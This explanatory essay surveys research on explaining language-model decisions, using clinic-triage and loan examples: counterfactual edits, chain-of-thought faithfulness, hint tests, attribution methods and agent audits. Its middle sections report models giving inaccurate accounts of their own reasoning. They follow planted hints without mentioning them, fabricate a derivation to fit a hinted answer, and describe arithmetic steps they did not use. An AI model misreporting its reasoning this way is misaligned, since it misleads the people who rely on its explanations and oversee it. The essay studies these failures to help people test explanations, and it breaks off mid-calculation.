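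The smallest edit to a text that alters the answer may not correspond to any change in the world. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to sound more emotional or more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender, and compared five language models with practising doctors. In cases where the majority of doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average and Qwen 2.5 32B's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8.

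These models are old, and Gourabathina and colleagues accept that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove a rewrite kept the medical meaning. But a search for the smallest change could well find a change in tone. An accurate explanation might then be "If you had written more calmly, the model would have answered 'routine'." That would help the clinic find a fault in its tool, but it would be terrible advice for a patient with chest pain.

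Deleting a symptom can cause a similar confusion. The shortened message could come from a patient who has no chest pain or from one who forgot to mention it, and the text doesn't show which. If the nurse wants to know how the model responds to patients without chest pain, the clinic should also run a version that replaces the phrase with "I have no chest pain".

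## Asking the model to explain itself

Searching for the smallest change that alters an answer can take thousands of calls. Asking the model why it answered "urgent" takes one. Its reply is a *self-explanation*, and the nurse could ask for one in several ways:

- He could ask after the model has answered. The model then writes a *rationale*, which is faithful if the factors it names affected the answer and it leaves out none that mattered much.
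- He could have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The model generates its answer from this text as well as from the patient's message, so the reasoning can help to produce the answer. It is faithful if the answer depended on the written steps and they include every important influence.
- He could ask for a prediction, such as whether the model would still answer "urgent" if the patient hadn't mentioned the stairs. He can check this by deleting the sentence and running the model again.

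A model's written reasoning can look complete but leave out part of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have found 13 in some way that it didn't write down.

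Researchers often treat such text as an explanation anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought reasoning. About 22% relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### The argument that language models can't explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a rationale is just more output. The model generates it token by token, exactly as it generated the answer. Nothing in this procedure looks up the weights, activations or training data behind the answer. If the model can't draw on that information, its rationale can't reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't solve this problem. Sarkar calls such rationales "exoplanations" because they come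 from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

The argument shows that nothing guarantees an accurate rationale, but it doesn't show that the model cannot give one. If the nurse asks his question in the same conversation, the model processes the patient's message again, and attention lets it use the intermediate results when generating each new token. Those results may include some information about what led to "urgent". Experiments are needed to determine whether models use this information to describe themselves accurately.

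Sarkar also counts LIME as a true explanation, although LIME can work from inputs and outputs alone. By that standard, a rationale that someone has tested by changing the input would deserve similar status.

### Hints that change the answer

Since nobody can observe the true reasons for a model's answer, researchers plant one. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it:

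faithfulness rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint / all switched answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues did an influential early study of this kind in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they rearranged the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right one always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often chose that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

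Newer models seem less vulnerable to this pattern. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical exam questions. When the favoured letter was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two academic tests. The hints included an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't simply omitting it to be brief.

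*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Mention rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

The large increase from the 2025 rate to the 2026 rate is weak evidence of progress, because the rate for DeepSeek-R1 itself rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of statements as mentioning the hint. A second way of judging the same texts gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

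Comparisons within Young's study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%, 15 points above the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, 12 points above the older QwQ-32B. The second way of judging also favoured the newer model in each pair. Written reasoning has probably become more faithful in these two families, at least on this test. But none of the 12 models tested is among the strongest closed models of late 2026, so the improvement may not extend to the models a clinic would buy.

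The rate also depended on the kind of hint. The reasoning mentioned hints from a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but a Stanford professor's opinion only 53.9% of the time. When the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%. The lower rate for the professor's opinion is worrying for clinical use, because a referral letter may contain a colleague's opinion.

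Customers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced it, which is a simpler explanation than Young's conclusion that models suppress the information.

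Asking for an explanation doesn't reliably fix this. Afolabi and colleagues also told their three closed models outright that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option for 74% to 85% of questions. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. Claude still followed 80% of the wrong hints, so being more open about them didn't mean its answers were safer.

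### Incomplete or false?

An explanation that doesn't mention the hint may simply be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that no short text can include everything that happens inside a model. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test in three small open models and replaced it with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of the reasoning had contributed to the answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

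They also let the models try repeatedly. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option.

The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is:

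1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This reaches 90% when p is only about 13%. A nurse who read a single rationale from such a model would miss the hint about seven times in eight. The clinic could still use the result by asking for several rationales and collecting every factor they name.

Some self-explanations are false as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a Claude model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit. In the same research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with a stored pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

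Models can also give false reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models, asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, argued for "yes" both times. The contradiction rate was as high as 13% for one model in commercial use, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The two low rates are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of false reasoning.

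The difficulty of the task seems to matter too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites work showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, written reasoning should be a better guide to how a model did a complicated drug calculation than to how it sorted a message that it could have sorted without writing out any reasoning.

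### Asking for the smallest change

A clinic could also ask the model what change would have altered its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested this on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, the models predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so the team could collect each model's answer for every one and find exactly where its answers changed. The team then asked the model to alter each house so that the model would have given the opposite answer.

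A useful edit has to be *valid*, meaning that the model really does give the other answer when it sees the altered house in a new conversation. It should also be *minimal*. The team measured how far valid edits overshot:

excess distance = distance to the proposed house − distance to the nearest house that flips the answer

The distance runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. When the team simply asked for a counterfactual, all of o3's edits were valid, but on house prices they overshot by 0.42 on average. When asked to change a cheaper house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house available, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. Knowing that the model would call that house expensive reveals almost nothing about how it judges ordinary houses.

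When asked for the smallest possible edit, o3 mostly produced edits that no longer changed the answer. The valid edits, which did change it, overshot the minimum by only 0.01. No model reliably produced edits that were both valid and minimal.

In the Irish loan example, suppose the lender's model would approve the woman's application once her monthly pay reached €2,600. If the model can't predict this threshold, it could suggest €6,000 to be safe, or €2,400 to stay close to her current €2,300. The higher figure would wrongly make the loan seem out of reach. If she got a rise to €2,400, the lender would refuse her again.

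The team ruled out some other explanations. o3 could always pick the nearest of four houses, so it understood the distance measure. Random variation wasn't the main problem either, since 91.4% of the failed edits from one model still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. In 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer. Explicitly telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

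These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Either way, the lender can use an oversized edit as a starting point. If the model approves the loan at €6,000 and refuses it at €2,300, the lender can test the midpoint and keep halving the gap. Seven rounds of 20 runs each take 140 calls and narrow the gap to less than €30. This works as long as higher pay never makes approval less likely.

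### Evidence that self-explanations help

Most hint tests measure what explanations leave out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what people could learn from them. They took 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had each one answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two facts. They did this both with and without the explanation. The score is:

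gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. By subject, it was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

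Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, for example). The models' own explanations were therefore better, but explanations from another company's model could provide about nine-tenths of the gain. The other model was also explaining its own answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well an outsider could have done by studying the original model.

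In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. They also trained each model to predict the other's answers, using the same kind of data. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other predicted its own. Any advantage a model has in predicting itself therefore seems to be slight, or absent in smaller models.

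Training may make self-explanations more faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning a factor only if changing that factor alters its decision. *CRoS* (2026) describes another method that made models more likely to mention hints in their reasoning, but in one of its examples, the trained model still switched from the right answer to the wrong one suggested by the hint.

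Making the improvement carry over to ordinary questions is harder. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions. Their own method, which trained models on changes to real users' prompts, carried over better. The models got much better at predicting the effects of new changes, and did about as well as the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did after reading the same conversations. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they misled the more capable predictors.

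### Using a rationale as an argument

A professional can sometimes use a rationale without knowing whether it is faithful. If the model writes that breathlessness with a swollen calf suggests a blood clot, and the nurse can confirm the symptoms and the medical claim, he has good reason to call the patient, even if the model's answer depended on something else. An engineer can likewise check each line of a load calculation without knowing how the model produced it.

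Sarkar favours this use. He suggests that when users ask for an explanation, the software should tell them that the model can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer. Such arguments can also persuade people to accept wrong answers, so the professional has to check them against something other than the model. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was in the main legal databases, where he could have looked it up.

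This kind of checking won't reveal a hidden influence on the model's answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness with a separate experiment instead of scoring it from the text alone. A doctor can judge whether a rationale is medically sound, but finding out whether it describes how the model reached its answer requires changing the input and checking the effect on the output.

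### Testing a stated reason

Karvonen and colleagues automated such experiments. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a short piece of code that returns random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two settings "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". When the software renamed the settings "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused the mistake.

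A full investigation involves 5 to 15 such changes, costs $1 to $2 when Claude Opus runs it, and needs only the tested model's inputs and outputs. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the tested model's activations, but none helped it predict which changes would matter. Even a clinic with access to activations might therefore have to run the same experiments.

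Suppose the clinic's model explains "urgent" by citing the swollen calf and the breathlessness. The clinic can change each factor and send every version 20 times. It should use new conversations that don't contain the rationale, and it shouldn't ask for reasons unless the original prompt did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may itself affect the decision. The results might be:

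| Change to the message | "Urgent" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Remove the sentence about the calf | 19 |
| "Today I feel fine on the stairs" | 18 |
| Both of these changes | 17 |
| "Now" instead of "Today" in the original | 4 |

The rationale would be unfaithful, because the symptoms listed in it had little or no effect and the word that mattered is missing. The clinic would have learned this from 100 calls. But nothing in the rationale suggested testing "today", so the clinic also has to change parts of the message that the rationale leaves out.

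Changing both symptoms together is essential, because either one alone may be enough for "urgent". Similar redundancy affects another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. They had their three closed models quote the facts behind each answer, then hid one quoted passage at a time. Hiding a passage changed the answer only about 10% of the time. They took this as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful, but many of the quoted facts may have supported the same diagnosis.

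Deleting facts lowered GPT-5's overall accuracy by two points. The team also reports that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is misleading because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. GPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the first share could be larger even though more answers got worse than improved.

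*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 medical exam questions, explanations of correct answers often scored lower for faithfulness than explanations of incorrect ones. Redundant facts may also help explain this result, since a correct diagnosis may have so much evidence behind it that no single fact is necessary.

A rationale can also name the right factors but give the wrong reason why they mattered. If the model answered "urgent" because the symptoms suggested a clot, it should give that answer less often when the message adds that a scan this morning found no clot in her leg or lungs. If it still answers "urgent" every time, a suspected clot probably wasn't the reason, and the clinic could test whether other possible causes of breathlessness explain the answer.

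## What an explanation made after the fact cannot show

The clinic can change a message and rerun the model to check whether a stated reason affected the answer. But it has to choose which changes to make and how to turn the results into scores, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same answer.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One remembered two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

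The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both. Even when rank was ignored, two closely related gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words. The team also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

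That network was much simpler than a modern language model. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, repeated the exercise with a small open language model that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. They listed the top words from five methods and calculated the overlap between each pair of lists:

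overlap = number of words on both lists / number of words on either list

SHAP and LIME had an average overlap of 0.31, meaning that fewer than a third of the words picked by either method were picked by both. For one abstract in the vaguest category, "general pathological", the overlap averaged 0.17 across all pairs of methods, and no word appeared on all five lists.

The team concludes that methods agree more where the model is more accurate. If that holds, a clinic could treat disagreement as a warning. But the comparison used only one abstract per category, and the pattern isn't consistent. The model was more accurate on heart disease than on digestive disease (84% against 77%), but the methods agreed slightly less on heart disease.

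*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods calculate different things, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. In the clinic's example, the chest pain scored 0 with leave-one-out and 0.4 as a Shapley value, and both scores were correct. Before interpreting a disagreement, users should check that both methods measured the same output, divided the text into the same units and made the same kind of changes to it.

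This explains the disagreement, but someone still has to choose the method. As with counterfactuals, a lender could pick whichever result suits it, so it should choose the method before it sees any scores.

Using a single method wouldn't remove all the instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated. Suppose applicants with higher pay also tend to pay higher rent. Of two equally accurate models, one might then rely on pay and the other on rent. If the ranking stays the same when the lender switches between them, it is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave pay and rent unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

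### The impossibility theorem

A borrower who reads that her pay counted against her will probably assume that a pay rise would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that she can't safely draw this conclusion from SHAP or from any similar method. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a set of comparison inputs, known as the baseline.
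- The method is *linear*. If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.
- The model could be almost anything that a reasonably large neural network can represent.
- The feature can take many values, as pay can, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.

The user sees the score and has to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way within that range, for example whether its output rises with pay. Let *sensitivity* be the chance of detecting this behaviour when it is present, and *specificity* the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the user applies to the score:

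sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin would get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender's model looks only at monthly pay, and the baseline consists of two applicants who earn €1,500 and €3,500. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the borrower's approval rate minus the average rate for the baseline. She earns €2,300. Here are three models that the lender might be using:

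| Monthly pay | Approval rate, model A | Approval rate, model B | Approval rate, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,500 (baseline) | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| €2,300 (the borrower) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| €2,700 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| €3,500 (baseline) | 100% | 50% | 80% |

The baseline average is 60% in every case, so her pay always scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Yet a rise to €2,700 would help her under model A, hurt her under model B and make no difference under model C. The score correctly compares her with the other two applicants but doesn't show what would happen if her pay changed.

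A feature's Shapley value can be zero even when changing the feature would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that wrongly treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so the team also trained networks on eight real datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because it isn't complete, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

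The theorem doesn't strictly cover a clinic that scores sentences as present or missing, because such features have only two values. But a similar problem arises there. The two symptoms, for example, had the same Shapley values whether the model needed both or only one.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. They calculate that checking ten features for any sensitivity to small changes could take about 20,000 queries. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, which nobody has for a closed language model. A question about one particular pay rise needs far fewer queries, and the lender got its answer about €2,700 from 20 runs.

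### Damaged text

Because deleting words can leave broken text, a changed answer may reflect the damage and not the missing content.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters by testing the same explanations in two ways. They kept the words that an explanation had marked as important and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. In one example, a model gave "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and gave an empty review 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score was 0.72, so the two words kept 79% of the difference:

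(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

When other words filled the gaps instead, the score dropped to 0.61 and the two words kept only 39%.

The team also compared each explanation with random selections of the same number of words. An explanation that beats half of them is no better than chance. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, explanations of a Llama model beat 86% of random selections when the team deleted the other words, but only 43% when it replaced them. The same explanations therefore looked faithful under one test and worse than random under the other. In the main comparison, the choice of test changed the verdict for five of the 28 combinations of model and task.

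These explanations came from attention and gradients, which a closed model doesn't provide, and the models were small. But a clinic that tests explanations from outside must also choose between deleting and replacing. If both give similar results, as they did for a Qwen model on the same task (77% and 78%), damage is less likely to be the cause.

Damaged text can also make a model do something other than the task. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that unnatural changes may lead a model to refuse. The clinic's model might reply to a shortened message by asking for more information. If the software counts every reply except "urgent" as zero, this request will look like evidence that the deleted sentence made the case urgent.

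The evidence for fluent replacements as a remedy is weaker than it looks. *LIME-LLM* beat standard LIME at picking out words that people had marked as important, so the test measured plausibility. The method also prompts its rewriting model to make half of the new texts point towards a different answer and half keep the original one, so which words the rewriting model treats as important affects the scores.

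*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an attribution counts as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of the changes and the model's training covered changes of that kind. A clinic can't check the second condition because it doesn't know how the provider trained the model. But this standard seems too strict for the clinic's purposes. Patients do send short messages that leave out symptoms, and if the model answers "routine" to such a message, it will also do so for a real patient, whatever its training covered.

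The clinic can limit the damage to the text by deleting whole sentences, and it can use a sentence that shouldn't affect the answer as a control. Suppose the original gets 20 "urgent" answers out of 20, but only 8 without the sentence about the stairs and 19 without the request for hay fever spray. Losing a sentence evidently wasn't enough by itself to change the answer. If deleting the spray request had reduced the count to 9, the clinic would have had little reason to think that the stairs mattered more than the spray.

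### Tests that repeat the method

Suppose a clinic ranks the sentences in an input by deleting them and seeing how the model's output changes, then checks the ranking by deleting the top-ranked sentences. The check largely repeats the first experiment, so if the damaged text made the ranking misleading, the check will probably seem to confirm it.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) shows that measured improvements in explanations can depend heavily on the attribution method used to test them. It describes training that made models' own explanations match the attributions from LIME. The explanations improved when tested against LIME, but hardly at all when tested against a gradient method. Likewise, training on the gradient method brought little improvement when the explanations were tested against LIME. Anyone who had used the same method for training and testing would have wrongly concluded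 that the models had become better at explaining themselves in general.

Even a separate test can be too easy to pass. Basu and Chakraborty applied two tests to the written reasoning of ten models available through APIs: their own, which includes random selections of text for comparison, and ERASER, an older benchmark that doesn't. The tests disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only ERASER's result was favourable. For DeepSeek V3 on medical exam questions, for example, the steps rated as important scored 0.79 out of 1 on ERASER's measure but beat only 21% of random selections. Removing almost any text makes answers worse, so a high score may be weak evidence that the explanation picked the right text.

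Human judgment also can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty tested three models and detected no correlation between how faithful an explanation was and how well it matched the words that people had marked.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that, without a known correct explanation, even a bad result is ambiguous. The explanations may be unfaithful, or the test may be unable to detect faithful ones. The paper describes a check using sentences that contain exactly one word expressing a positive or negative feeling, each paired with a copy without that word. If a test can't detect an effect in these pairs, a poor score on ordinary text is not good evidence against an explanation.

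The clinic can test its explanation method by planting a cue, as researchers do with hints when they test self-explanations. It adds a rule to a copy of its instructions, such as "mark the message 'routine' if it mentions hay fever", and keeps the messages whose answers change. The sentence mentioning hay fever is a known cause of those changes, so the clinic can count how often the method ranks it first. To measure false positives, it can run the same messages without the rule and count how often the method still ranks that sentence first.

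A planted cue tests the method on one strong and simple cause. Suppose the method finds it in all 20 messages. It could still miss up to about 14% of such cues, because a method with that miss rate would get 20 out of 20 one time in twenty:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The method may miss weak or redundant influences in ordinary messages much more often than it misses a cue that reliably changes the answer. Failure to find such a cue is therefore more informative than success, because it means the clinic shouldn't use the method to look for subtler ones.

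### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

Suppose the lender has a perfectly faithful explanation. The borrower may still not be able to show that the refusal was wrong.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what people can prove by combining an explanation with common sense. Suppose the lender's model approves the borrower at €2,600 a month and refuses her at €2,590. It seems wrong to treat two nearly identical applicants differently, but even if it is, the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. The model is probably wrong about loan size for people like her, but she might still be a bad risk.

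The three researchers prove that, even if the borrower's common sense is right, LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors can show only that the model makes an error *somewhere* near her case. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is a weak reason to overturn the decision to refuse her.

They think three other kinds of evidence can do more. One is *incorrect information*. If one of the missed phone bills belonged to somebody with the same name, and the model approves the corrected application, the lender can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model. Another is *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that the model never received, such as the borrower's signed contract for a better-paid job.

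The third is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the lender trained ten equally accurate models in the same way, and seven refuse her while three approve. Whichever decision her information supports, at least three of the models got it wrong:

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

This shows that the refusal depended partly on luck, though not that the lender's model is one of the wrong ones. A lender that rents a closed model can't retrain it ten times, but it could send her application to other models that did equally well on its past loans. That is a looser test than the one the theorem describes.

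Their argument is less damaging to outside methods than it first appears. To use a corrected phone record, the borrower needs someone to change the input and rerun the model, which API access allows. Freiesleben and colleagues want people in her position to be able to run a limited number of such tests themselves. She could then test the effect of changing her address, which the lender has a reason not to test. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives a similarly pessimistic assessment of ready-made counterfactuals and makes much the same proposal.

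An important exception is disputes about what a lender is allowed to consider, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. In these disputes, an explanation can show that a decision had a forbidden cause, even if it doesn't show that the decision was inaccurate. For example, if the model refuses an applicant only when her surname suggests a particular ethnic group, she may have a strong legal complaint even if she would never have repaid the loan.

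### Worse explanations for some people

Explanations can be good on average but poor for particular groups. Suppose a clinic trains a simple classifier to imitate its closed model, and the two agree on 92% of messages from patients writing in their first language but only 62% of the rest. If one patient in ten writes in a second language, the overall figure still looks respectable:

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.89

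Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cites a finding that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. One cause is that groups with little data are harder to model. Another is that an explanation may suggest changes that only some people can make. People may also differ in how well they can understand and act on an explanation, and according to the survey, no existing measure captures this.

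Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that language matters too. In tests on six languages other than English, explanations beat from 12% to 83% of random selections, depending on the model, the language and the type of test. Some of this variation came from the texts rather than the languages. GPT-2's explanations beat 52% of random selections on original German reviews, but 34% on English reviews translated into German. The clinic can't assume that a method it has tested on English messages works equally well on Polish ones, so it should report results for each language separately.

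Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations made after the fact can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They are right, because no set of tests covers every way a model could treat groups differently. Finding unfairness is easier, since a single well-designed comparison can reveal it. They also cite evidence that someone can deliberately make explanations misleading, which is another reason to have an independent person run the tests.

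### When the model searches and acts

Suppose the clinic replaces its tool, which reads a message and returns an answer, with an agent that reads the message, looks up the patient's record, searches the medical guidelines and books a call. If the clinic deletes the sentence about the contraceptive pill, the agent may search for something else, find different guidance and reach a different decision. The score for that sentence therefore includes the effects of any such changes.

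Write f(x, T) for the share of urgent bookings when the message is x and the tools return T. The original message leads to the results T, and the message without the pill, x′, leads to T′. The clinic can measure two effects:

total effect = f(x, T) − f(x′, T′)

direct effect = f(x, T) − f(x′, T)

To measure the total effect of mentioning the pill, the clinic removes it from the message and reruns everything, including the search. To measure the direct effect, it makes the same change but gives the agent the original search results. Suppose the agent books an urgent call every time with the original message, 50% of the time when the clinic reruns everything without the pill, and 95% of the time when it keeps the original results. The total effect is 0.50 and the direct effect is 0.05. Mentioning the pill mattered mainly because it prompted a search that found guidance on blood clots.

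Measuring the direct effect requires stored search results and a way to feed them back to the agent. The clinic has both if it runs the tools itself, but probably not if the provider runs the searches on its own servers. The clinic also can't hold the agent's hidden reasoning fixed.

Researchers have begun to score the steps of an agent's history as well as the words of its prompt. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides the history into user requests, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark for long histories and notes that some actions have one main cause, while others can be explained only by a chain of steps.

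One action can also need several explanations. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), a customer service agent cancels a flight. An auditor who asks why the agent was allowed to cancel will find the answer in the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while one who asks where it got the reservation number will find it in the customer's first request. The team built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, each with one correct source.

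Their system never queries the model that acted. Three small open models read the history and rank its steps according to the auditor's question. If they disagree about the top step, another language model chooses among their leading candidates. On 1,041 questions about agents running on GPT-4.1, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that read the history and answered directly, found it 60.4% of the time. Newer models have since replaced Sonnet 4.6, so the comparison is dated.

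"Correct" here means that the system chose the step that annotators had identified as the source. The team says this traces an action through the visible history but doesn't establish what caused it inside the model. In the team's comparison using agents built on open models, some small models were better than the acting model at finding sources, even though they were worse at predicting its actions. This suggests that doing well on the benchmark depends more on understanding the documents than on knowing how a particular model works.

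Such a trace can still be very useful. If a patient dies, an investigator might learn from the log that the agent opened the wrong person's record, without knowing anything about the model's activations.

Finding the step where an agent first went wrong is harder. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 agent histories and asked models to identify the step responsible for a false statement. The best model succeeded 41.1% of the time overall and only 11.6% when the mistake involved using a tool. An investigator could use these guesses to decide where to look first, but would still have to read the rest of the log.

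### Claims that outside tests can support

Many of these problems arise when someone uses a few experiments to support a general account of why the model answered as it did. A claim about only those experiments needs much less evidence.

Suppose the clinic sends one message 200 times with the name Emma and 200 times with the name Fatima, and changes nothing else. The model answers "urgent" 180 times for Emma and 150 times for Fatima. The difference is 15 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is:

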